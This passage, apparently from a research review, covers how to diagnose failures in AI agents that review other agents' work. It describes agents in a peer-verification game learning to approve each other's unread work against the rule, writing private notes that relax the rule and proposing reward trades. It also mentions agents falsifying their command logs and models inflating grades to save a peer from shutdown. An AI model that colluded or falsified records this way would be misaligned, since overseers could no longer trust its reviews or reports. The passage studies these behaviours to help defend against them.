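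Each model agreed with human reviewers about as closely as other humans did. But all eight together were only as good as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even the pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

According to Newsroom America, all nine adjudicators went against the conference on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones, so the unanimous recommendation was not an isolated case. By this measure, they did better with human reviews. Newsroom America gives no figure for adjudicators that read only the paper, so it's unclear whether the AI reviews misled them or just helped them less than the human ones did.

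The comparison also favours human reviews because the people who made the conference's decisions had read them. An adjudicator that blindly followed those reviews would often have reached the same decision. A conference can also be wrong about a paper. The figures show that an adjudicator's verdict depends heavily on whose reviews it reads, but measuring how often that dependence leads to a mistake would require a test on papers with known faults.

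A research paper is partly an account of work that the reviewer usually can't inspect. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, tested how AI reviewers score papers after a language model rewrites that account. The reviewers gave the rewritten papers significantly higher scores because of their style.

### Following the majority

In the conference study, reviewers that discussed a submission mostly converged rather than correcting one another. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

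*The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) tested debate among identical models. Teams of ten copies of a small model exchanged reasons over three rounds while working on difficult mathematics and knowledge questions. The study compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone, and with copies that read reasons taken from unrelated problems. The last group controlled for the possibility that a model may change its answer just because it has more text to read. Copies working alone did better than those in unguided debate.

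An overseer can distinguish persuasion from conformity by having each reviewer record a verdict before the discussion, then checking how often reviewers who began in the minority switch sides. Suppose they switch 65% of the time when the majority is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Good arguments should be easier to make for a correct verdict than for an incorrect one, so rates this close suggest that the reviewers are responding to the number of colleagues on the other side. Rates of 65% and 15% would be evidence of persuasion.

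### How much reliance is justified

Judges are right to move somewhat toward the author's account if authors who sound confident make fewer mistakes. They are also right to move somewhat toward an earlier score if such scores tend to be accurate. The scores shown by Kapetanovic and colleagues were random, so following them could only do harm, but the judges did not know that, and in ordinary use a previous rejection is a good reason for caution. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites research that recommends assessing judges on how selectively they trust, and not only on how well they resist influence.

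The author's record shows how much trust is justified. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 past submissions whose quality later became clear from a source other than the reviewer. The author sounded confident about 800 of them, of which 48 were faulty (6%), and doubtful about the other 200, of which 24 were faulty (12%). The value of a confident account, compared with a doubtful one, is the ratio of the odds that the work is sound:

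value of the account = (752 / 48) / (176 / 24) = 15.7 / 7.3 ≈ 2.1

A reviewer should therefore require about 2.1 times as much evidence to reject confident work as to reject doubtful work. On the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to a certain movement of the cut-off:

justified shift = ln(value of the account) / d′

The logarithm appears because each equal step in the cut-off multiplies the required evidence by the same factor. The reviewer in the two-by-two example has an average d′ of about 1.2, so the justified shift is 0.76 / 1.2, or about 0.63 standard deviations. Its actual shift was about 1.36, which would be justified only if a confident account raised the odds about fivefold.

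The next table starts from the reviewer's approval rates with doubtful accounts and applies only the justified shift.

| | Doubtful account | Confident account, justified | Confident account, observed | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work approved | 70% | 88% | 98% | 10 |
| Faulty work approved | 30% | 54% | 75% | 21 |

So the record justifies about 21 of the 36.5 points by which the account moved approval, and the remaining 15.5 or so are deference. The excess approval does little harm on sound work, where it even spares the author some false alarms, but on faulty work it lets 21 more faults in every hundred through on the author's word.

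This estimate probably overstates how much the account should influence the reviewer. An author's confidence may come from tests that the reviewer has also run, in which case the reviewer learns little from the account. The overseer can correct for this by having the reviewer judge past submissions without any account, then calculating the account's value separately for those it approved and those it rejected. If, within each group, submissions with confident accounts were correct no more often than those with doubtful ones, the whole 36.5 points is excess. The record also has to come from similar work, since an author that is reliable about small bug fixes may be overconfident about security.

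### Withholding, delaying or checking the account

The simplest remedy is to withhold the account. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe omitting irrelevant earlier scores as the direct safeguard. But an account can contain information the reviewer needs, such as the purpose of a change or the user's permission for a risky command. The overseer can often supply this from the original source, for instance by giving the reviewer the user's own message instead of the author's description of it.

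Withholding such notes from a judge also removes useful corrections. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, judges saw notes that contradicted the verdicts they had reached on their own. True notes corrected 30% of the verdicts Claude Sonnet 4.6 had gotten wrong, while false notes overturned 18% of those it had gotten right. A one-line instruction to distrust earlier opinions and decide from the evidence cut the harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

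Which is better depends on whether the reviewer or the earlier opinion tends to be right when the two disagree. The table shows how often the final verdict would be correct in those disagreements, based on the flip rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Treatment of the earlier opinion | Reviewer right alone in 50% of disagreements | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown without comment | 56% | 64% | 72% |
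| Shown with an instruction to distrust it | 54% | 66% | 78% |
| Shown with a checklist of evidence to cite | 52% | 61% | 71% |
| Withheld | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Withholding the opinion is most accurate if the reviewer is right in more than about 71% of disagreements, and showing it without comment is most accurate below about 58%. Between those points, the instruction does slightly better than either. These break-even points apply to one model and to notes that claimed an expert's authority, so an overseer should measure both flip rates for its own reviewer.

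Instructions also work inconsistently across tasks. In experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning to disregard earlier verdicts removed the average loss of accuracy on the business messages but did not reduce the fall in scores on a summarisation task. Asking the model to reason step by step made that fall larger.

A second option is to have the reviewer give a verdict before reading the account. *Who Makes the Decision?* uses a test of this kind, in which the model judges a transaction before it sees the score from an earlier stage. If the reviewer may revise the verdict after reading the account, the account can still sway the final verdict, but the overseer has both verdicts on record and can count how many revisions were improvements. This requires a second pass over each submission. The overseer can avoid revisions by keeping the first verdict and using Bayes' rule to adjust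 the odds for the author's record.

The third option is to treat the account as a list of claims to check. If the author writes that all tests pass, the reviewer runs them and gives no credit for the statement itself. In principle this keeps the useful part of an account. Brown and colleagues similarly recommend that a judge credit an earlier opinion only when the judge's own investigation confirms it. The helpful flips worth keeping are the ones that came from better investigation, about a third of them in their experiment.

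This has proved hard to achieve with a prompt. The checklist in the table required the judge to work out what the task demanded and to cite an observed result for each demand. It reduced harmful flips only from 18% to 16%, while helpful flips fell from 30% to 19%. Another version used a second pass to overturn any rejection that did not cite a specific failure. It kept nearly all the helpful flips, at 29%, but harmful flips again fell only to 16%. Telling a judge to collect more evidence helps little when it has already found the right answer and then abandons it.

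*Who Makes the Decision?* addresses the weakness of prompts by changing the system's structure. It also notes that the earlier score may feed a fixed rule that can override the model. In that case, hiding the score from the model makes its verdict more independent but may not change the final decision. An overseer who withholds an author's account should therefore check that the reviewer's verdict determines what happens to the work.

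## Whether the evidence was read, and how collusion forms

Changing an author's name or account shows what influences a reviewer's verdict, but it requires an experiment. The record of an ordinary review can show whether the reviewer had the evidence in front of it when it decided. A reviewer that never opened the test results can't have checked them, however sensible its reasons sound. The record also helps distinguish deference from collusion, which look alike from the verdicts alone.

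### The process check

The overseer uses the review rule to list everything a reviewer must open for a proper review. For a code change, that might be the changed files, the project's test output, and the log of the commands the author ran. The overseer then compares this list with what the reviewer received and what it opened before giving its verdict. One review might look like this.

| Required evidence | Reached the reviewer | Opened before the verdict |
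|---|---|---|
| Six changed files | All six | All six |
| Output of the project's tests | Full output | No |
| Log of the author's commands | Only the author's summary | Nothing to open |

If the reviewer approved this change, it did so without reading two pieces of evidence. It skipped test output that it had, and it could not have read a log that the system never sent. Stricter instructions might get the reviewer to read the test output, but they would not supply the missing log.

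The author's own description of a change doesn't count as evidence. A coding agent's trajectory records what it read, changed, ran and abandoned, but a conventional review includes only the changed lines and the agent's description of them. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Needs in Code Review* that reviewers need material from the trajectory, with the agent's claims kept separate from the recorded outputs of its tools. They also propose marking whether each check came from the project's own tests or from a script the agent wrote. If the agent misunderstood the task, its script may contain the same misunderstanding and pass incorrect work.

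The overseer also needs a rule for what counts as checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives one for agents that check their own work, and it suits reviewers too. Running tests, trying the program on a concrete input and deliberately inspecting a finished file all count. Remarks such as "looks correct" don't count, nor do commands that only help the agent understand the task. A narrow check counts only for the property it tested.

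*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking an author's claims even when there are no grounds for suspicion. If the author reports a test result, the reviewer should confirm that it comes from the version under review. If the author explains why something failed, the reviewer should look for evidence that isolates that cause. A false claim that passes review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report rather than retrace the steps behind it.

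Software can do much of the comparison, sometimes better than an AI reviewer can. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which two AI verifiers judged 30 files of evidence about changes to computer networks. Twenty-four files had one visible defect each, such as an outdated snapshot or a later observation that contradicted an earlier one. Both verifiers accepted all 24, while a simple rule-based checker rejected them and accepted the six clean files. The test favored the checker, because the researchers wrote its rules for the four kinds of defect in the files, and it would miss a fifth kind. But a list of required evidence is a similarly narrow rule, so software can enforce it.

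The record must be kept where neither the author of the work nor its reviewer can tamper with it, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified the record of their own commands. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed log. Software attached to the program that runs the agent would record each prompt, tool call and result. It would then sign a statement linking those logs to the outcome, such as a reviewed code change, and a later check would block any work whose record was missing or failed verification. The signature exposes later edits, but Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, point out that it can't prevent deletion or show that the log was complete. They describe the design but do not report that it is in use.

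### Two rates to report

An approval given without the evidence that the rule requires is an unverified acceptance. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, measure it alongside the verification rate:

unverified acceptance rate = approvals without the required evidence / all verdicts

verification rate = verdicts with the required evidence / all verdicts

Suppose a reviewer gives 200 verdicts, 180 of them approvals. It had the complete evidence for 120 of the verdicts, so its verification rate is 60%. Of those 120 verdicts, 105 were approvals. The other 75 approvals were unverified, so its unverified acceptance rate is 75 of 200 verdicts, or 37.5%. This rate cannot be calculated from the 90% approval rate alone.

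Luo and colleagues count evidence as present once it has reached the reviewer. An overseer with a log of the reviewer's tool calls can be stricter and count only evidence the reviewer opened.

How the overseer recognises evidence also affects both rates. Luo and colleagues cut each work log into pieces of 50 characters and required at least 99% of the pieces to appear word for word in the messages the reviewer received. In one test, 36% of the approvals that this check classed as unverified came after the reviewer had received the complete log in a slightly different format, and another 27% came after it had received at least 90% of the log. Someone should therefore read a sample of the flagged approvals before blaming the reviewer.

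### Evidence that a reviewer can't use

A reviewer may open all the evidence and still miss the fault. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied patches that left out some required behaviour. One was supposed to make the web framework Django reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of query. Nothing looks wrong in the changed lines, which check whether the value is in a list containing True and False, but the programming language Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through.

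A small model that saw only the patches accepted all nine omissions in one test set. A larger model given the author's full, raw record still caught only 17% of the omissions, and that record was not the most useful input for any of the six reviewers.

Guo and colleagues sort evidence into three kinds by who vouches for it. Testimony is the patch author's own text, including test output that appears in its record. Structured evidence is material that the review system has selected and organised without checking. Grounded evidence comes from a check that the review system ran itself. With structured evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective patches in the same test set but rejected 86% of acceptable ones. When given the official test results, GPT-4.1 and one other model each classified all 122 patches in a second set correctly.

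Most new work has no official tests to settle whether a patch is correct. When Guo and colleagues used automatic checks and generated tests instead, the review system caught 76% of defective patches but also rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Missing evidence proves that an approval was unsupported, but a complete record doesn't prove that the reviewer understood what it opened. The overseer still needs planted faults to test that.

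### The peer-verification game

Some reviewers insist on the evidence at first and later stop. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, built a game in which this happens reliably. Two AI agents play for ten episodes. In each episode, every agent completes its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and keeps a log of the tools it used. The agents exchange messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

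The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete, unedited log. But the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters each. Agents therefore can never send the complete log, so the rule always requires a rejection.

After the verdicts, each agent earns 10 points if it judged its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judged its work correctly. Each agent then learns the result, writes a private note about it, and remembers everything in later episodes.

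Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained at least one collusive episode, but the first episode of a run was never collusive. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for testing, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, but still colluded in 82% of episodes.

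The agents' private notes record the change. After the game had marked several rejections as wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and in the next episode it accepted. Of 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

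### Why blind approval pays

Luo and colleagues traced the change to the points. Suppose the partner's work is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer has no evidence about the particular piece in front of it. On average, the two verdicts earn:

accepting = 10*p*

rejecting = 10(1 − *p*)

Accepting blindly scores higher than following the rule whenever *p* is above one half. The agents in the game got about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points and following the rule earned 1.3. The feedback was accurate, so an agent that followed the rule was marked wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

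An obvious correction is an extra penalty for approving faulty work. Luo and colleagues analysed a version in which a correct verdict earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, with a further loss of λ for accepting work that is faulty. The averages are then:

accepting = *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

rejecting = (1 − *p*) − *p*

Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives the penalty above which rejecting pays more:

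λ = (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

| Partner's work that is right | Blind acceptance earns in the game | Rejection earns in the game | Penalty needed (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

The required penalty grows without limit as authors improve, because a better author triggers it less often. A penalty that was right for last year's author would be too small for this year's. A very large penalty also makes training erratic, since a few rare failures dominate the reward.

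A penalty for missing evidence avoids this. If every acceptance without the log loses *c* points, whether or not the work is right, accepting earns 10*p* − *c*. Accepting is then worthwhile only if *c* is below 10(2*p* − 1), which is never more than 10. The developer can therefore set a single penalty above 10 without knowing how good the author is.

### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues used this idea to train agents out of the behaviour with PROVE, a method that scores a verdict by whether the log arrived.

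| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores a full point more than accepting, however reliable the partner is. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so rejecting everything doesn't earn the best score. During training, the agents still saw the original points and feedback, and only the hidden training signal changed.

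The method also gives each message, note and verdict its own score. A private note, for example, gets the score of the agent's next verdict, because the note influences that verdict. The agents' work on their own tasks gets a separate score. When Luo and colleagues left that part out, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on new task sequences of ten episodes. Collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and unverified acceptances fell from 72.5% of verdicts to 5.5%, with no detectable change in task success. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The result held when the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit.

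After a rejection that the game marked as wrong, the trained agents still wrote notes that relaxed the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. The acceptance rate in the episode after such a note fell more, from 72% for untrained agents to 9% for trained agents.

An agent that rejected everything would also score perfectly on collusion in this game, so Luo and colleagues ran a second version in which the log could get through. There the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work whose complete log had arrived, compared with 92.0% for the untrained agents, which suggests that training had not simply made them reject work indiscriminately.

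The results on faulty work in the second version are less impressive. The published rates imply that the trained agents rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces of work, and the untrained agents 8 of 26. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. Training had taught the agents to wait for the evidence, but they still accepted more than half of the faulty work even though they could have read the log. The reward gives them only a modest incentive to read closely. Once the log has arrived, an agent that always accepts gets an average reward of 0.74 if 87% of the work is sound, while a perfect judge gets 1.

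PROVE also depends on a rule that software can check, such as "Approve only after the tests pass." Software can't check a rule that requires a reviewer to find an argument convincing. Luo and colleagues trained one model in one game and have not tested whether an agent that learns to obey one review rule will obey another.

### After collusion has formed

An overseer who discovers two agents approving each other's work without reading it might stop the reward or replace one of them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both responses, and several others, in a version of the game with only code-checking tasks and two messages per agent. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had accepted each other's work twice, saved their history, and restarted each pair from that point with one thing changed. There were 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later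 episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
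| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward had started the collusion. Pairs that never received one did not collude in any episode. But once collusion had formed, stopping the reward did little to end it, even when the agents received a notice that the reward had stopped. In a case where the protocol required a rejection, one DeepSeek agent wrote: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

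The 10-point penalty applied to every acceptance without the log. It made rejecting the better choice for any *p* below 1, so these agents continued a practice that now lost them points. They had only four episodes to notice this. Adding a message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6-Luna, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because they count only mutual acceptance. With the reward stopped, the newcomer followed the rule and never accepted, so the two agents could not accept each other's work. The agent that kept its memory still accepted unread work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. An overseer who tracked only mutual approvals would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone, which is a reason to calculate unverified acceptance for each reviewer separately.

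While the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs in which both agents were new. For Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, with or without an experienced partner. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

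Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but wiping only part of them usually did not. Cahyono separately removed the old messages, the private notes and the reasons given for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part, and ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its old messages.

Repairing the channel was the most effective change. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through and planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents then read the logs, and they accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The colluding agents were evidently still able and willing to review, but had learned to do without evidence they could not get.

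These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a small pilot with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

Most agents in the game did not plot together, although the word "collusion" suggests that they did. Their instructions told them to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and these aims conflicted because they could always comply by rejecting but could never meet the condition for approval. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to such a rule. For Cahyono, the real problem is that agents keep doing it after the reward has stopped.

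The agents also did little to protect their partners. In one test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they answered "no". In those episodes, colluding agents accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, then told the auditor the truth all 60 times. They behaved quite differently from models that inflated grades to save another agent from shutdown.

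Even so, both agents break the review rule to their own advantage, which is enough to count as collusion under a definition based on the rule. The overseer loses the value of the review even though most of the work was sound. Before training, the agents Luo and colleagues tested accepted 81% of the faulty work (21 of 26 pieces) and 71% of the sound work (124 of 174). By Goldman's test, approvals like these give the overseer no reason to trust the work more.

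Some pairs did make a deal. One Gemini agent proposed that both should accept whenever their conclusions seemed reasonable, since neither could send a full log. The single collusive episode after PROVE training was even closer to a trade, with one agent planning to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine, prioritizing reward maximization". A reviewer that merely defers has no reason to write this, so such notes can distinguish a deal from deference when verdicts can't. In Cahyono's experiments, however, collusion almost always continued after the reward ended, whether or not it had begun with an explicit agreement.

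Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion by its harm to the joint goal. A group of agents colludes if its coordinated choices make the result worse by at least some chosen amount, Δ:

value of the normal result − value of the result with the group's choices ≥ Δ

Whether mutual approval meets this definition depends on the goal. If the goal is to score points in the game, a pair that accepts blindly does better, averaging 17.4 points per agent per episode against 2.6 for a pair that obeys. If the goal is to minimise harm from wrong verdicts, the result depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of 100 pieces of work, accepting everything lets 13 faulty ones through, while rejecting everything blocks 87 sound ones, so blind approval does more harm than blanket rejection only if a missed fault is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A definition based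 on harm is useful where someone can state the goal precisely. In review, a definition based on the rule is easier to apply, because an overseer can check it without first agreeing on how bad each mistake is.

Nakamura and colleagues measured the harm from collusion in simulated teams that scheduled meetings, assigned software jobs or transferred hospital patients. They gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents compared with runs without the channel. This is weak evidence, because any increase counted and chance alone would produce an increase in about half the models. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its joint interest, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models.

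The agents' messages did not reliably predict their actions. Without instructions to collude, only 2 of the 19 models wrote noticeably more collusive messages, and some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". They infer collusion from behaviour and make no claim about intent. They also can't tell whether the private channel mattered because it was secret or because it gave the pair more room to communicate.

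Agents may not need to communicate to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Agents built from the same model often make the same choice, so matching alone isn't enough to tell whether they were coordinating. The equivalent in review would be two agents that each learn, without discussing it, to approve work they haven't read.

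### Looking for collusion inside a model

If messages can mislead, an overseer might look for collusion in the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that reads this activity while the model writes. Published probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that most of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes.

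In the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A published type of probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing). A probe trained on examples that included refusers reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. In a second task, where a board of agents decided whether to approve flawed code, removing the instruction lowered the score from 1.00 to about 0.75.

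Timing can also inflate the results. If the probe runs after the agents have voted, the outcome is already in the text, and a rule that looks for votes for the colluders' choice scores 0.99. The same rule detects nothing before the vote. Comparisons with monitors that read the public conversation can also be unfair, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's choice before the vote, which left such monitors little to find.

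Mohsin and Rahman then tried to detect the decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. With the instruction removed, the probe still partly separated the two groups, scoring 0.73. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 reviews involved collusion, it would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 99 others.

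When the researchers trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no instruction mentioned it, a probe separated those agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the cut-off chosen on the earlier data, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents. An overseer would have to reset the cut-off on known honest work before using the probe.

In all these cases, somebody had planted the goal. On the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, where collusion arose by itself, the probe did no better than chance. A classifier based only on the words the agents used scored 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. Mohsin and Rahman had not retrained the probe for this game, so a better one may be possible. An overseer of the game can find the unsupported approvals without either tool, by comparing the logs with the messages. What the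 agents wrote is more useful afterwards, for working out why they approved.

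## Combining the results and choosing a remedy

Each test rules out only some explanations, so an overseer has to read the results together. Suppose an AI reviewer, M, judges 2,000 code changes a month from one AI author and approves 1,940 of them, or 97%.

### A full diagnosis

Experts judge a random 200 of the approvals again and find that 12 should have been rejections. At that rate, M approved about 116 faulty changes. The experts also check all 60 rejections and find that 44 were correct and 16 were false alarms. M therefore reviewed about 160 faulty changes, a base rate of 8%, and caught 44 of them, or 27.5%. Its false alarm rate was 16 out of 1,840, or 0.9%. Because the sample is so small, the true catch rate could be from about 18% to 42%, but even 42% is low.

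Counting amendments makes M look more active, since 400 submissions (20%) changed before approval. But when the overseer traces the changes, only 20 (1% of all submissions) removed a real fault that the author would have left in place. The experts counted 160 faults in the versions that received M's verdict, so these 20 are additional. Including them, M stopped 64 of 180 faults, or 36%.

M rejected a larger share of the faulty submissions when the author had expressed doubt about them. The author expressed doubt about only 100 submissions, so the experts can check them all. They find 20 faulty ones, of which M rejected 17, or 85%. That leaves about 140 faulty ones among the 1,900 submissions that the author sounded confident about, and M rejected 27 of those, or 19%. M may be following the author's tone, or the faults may be easier to see in the submissions that the author expressed doubt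 about.

To find out which, the overseer builds 200 pairs of sound and faulty changes and gives them to M with no account from the author, with a tentative account, and with a confident one.

| Author's account | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Doubtful | 84% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Confident | 22% | 0.5% | 1.8 |

M catches 78% of the faults when it sees only the work, which rules out inability and general leniency as the main problem. Adding a confident account of the work lowers that to 22%, close to the 19% in ordinary use. M's ability to detect faults falls a little, but most of the drop comes from a higher cut-off for flagging them.

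Part of that shift is justified, because this author's confidence is evidence that a change is sound. The odds that a change was sound were 1,760 to 140 when the author sounded confident and 80 to 20 when it sounded doubtful, so confidence raised the odds by a factor of about 3.1. That justifies raising the cut-off by about 0.58 standard deviations, but M raised it by about 1.58. With only the justified shift, M would have caught 66% of the faults that came with a confident account, and the 44-percentage-point shortfall from that rate is due to deference.

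Changing the named author makes no difference. M catches 76% to 79% of the faults whether the work is attributed to its own model, a rival model or a person, and 77% when it is told that repeated rejections will lead to the author's withdrawal. According to the logs, M opened all the required evidence before 1,880 of its 1,940 approvals. The other 60, which make up 3% of all verdicts, are unverified acceptances. They were no more common at the end of the month than at the start, M proposes no deal in its notes, and only 4 of the 60 changes were faulty. Collusion by approving work unchecked can't explain the other 112 faults that M missed, because M opened the required evidence in those cases.

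The diagnosis is that M defers to a confident author. If M judged each change before reading the author's account of it, and real faults were as easy to find as planted ones, it would catch about 125 faults a month instead of 44. It would also reject 92 sound changes instead of 16, and its approval rate would fall to 89%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that expresses such an improvement in one number:

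verifier gain = share of approved work that is sound − share of submitted work that is sound

M's gain is now 94% − 92%, or 2 percentage points. Judging before reading would raise it to 6 points, and a perfect reviewer would reach 8.

### Matching results to causes

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses planted faults at every workable cut-off, whatever the author's name or account | Inability | No |
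| Misses planted faults but raises almost no false alarms, and catches many more with a stricter cut-off | Leniency | No |
| Misses more faults under one author's name, or when a rejection would harm the author | Favouritism | No |
| Misses more faults when the author sounds confident, beyond what the author's record justifies | Deference | No |
| Learns over repeated dealings to approve without evidence, and stops when its memory is fresh | Collusion | No |
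| Misses its own faults more than other models' faults, with all names hidden | Favouritism or a shared blind spot | Yes |
| Approves without opening the evidence from the first session | Deference, leniency or too small a budget | Yes |
| Misses mainly faults in high-stakes code | Leniency where rejection is costly, or inability on harder code | Yes |
| Catches planted faults but misses real ones | Deference, recognition of the test, or planted faults that are too easy | Yes |

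Models commonly miss their own faults. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how often models that answer questions about medical images accepted answers known to be wrong. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how permissive each verifier was and how readily verifiers accepted each model's errors. General leniency therefore can't explain the pattern, but a blind spot that affects both answering and checking could.

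### Remedies

The remedy for inability is a stronger reviewer or better evidence, and a rise in d′ will confirm that the change has worked. For leniency, the remedy is a different cut-off, and the only drawback is more false alarms. If the problem is favouritism, the overseer should hide the author's name and any information about how a rejection would affect the author, and run each review in a fresh conversation. If the reviewer recognises its own style in the work, hiding the name won't be enough and another model has to do the review.

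If the problem is deference, the reviewer should commit to a verdict before reading the author's account. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives modest support for this from a related experiment. Models checked their own reasoning either with the full response in view or by writing check questions and answering them separately before judging. Answering separately raised recall, the share of relevant cases identified, from 55% to 59% without adding false positives.

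Remedying collusion requires a rule that no approval counts without the required evidence, and clearing reviewers' memory before each review. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that human agencies rotate their staff so that overseers don't grow too close to the people they oversee. Rotation alone may be less effective for AI reviewers, because colluding agents that kept their memories also accepted work from new partners without reading it. The paper also warns that harsh penalties can make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately, which in review would mean rejecting nearly everything.

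The wrong remedy can make M reject sound work. Suppose the overseer mistook M's deference for leniency and made M's cut-off strict enough to catch 66% of the faults that come with confident accounts. On the bell-curve assumption, M would then reject about half of the sound work that the author had expressed doubt about, which would heavily penalise the author for its candour.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

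An agent may also notice a fault and leave it for somebody else, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided up the task and eight coders each built a part. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models.

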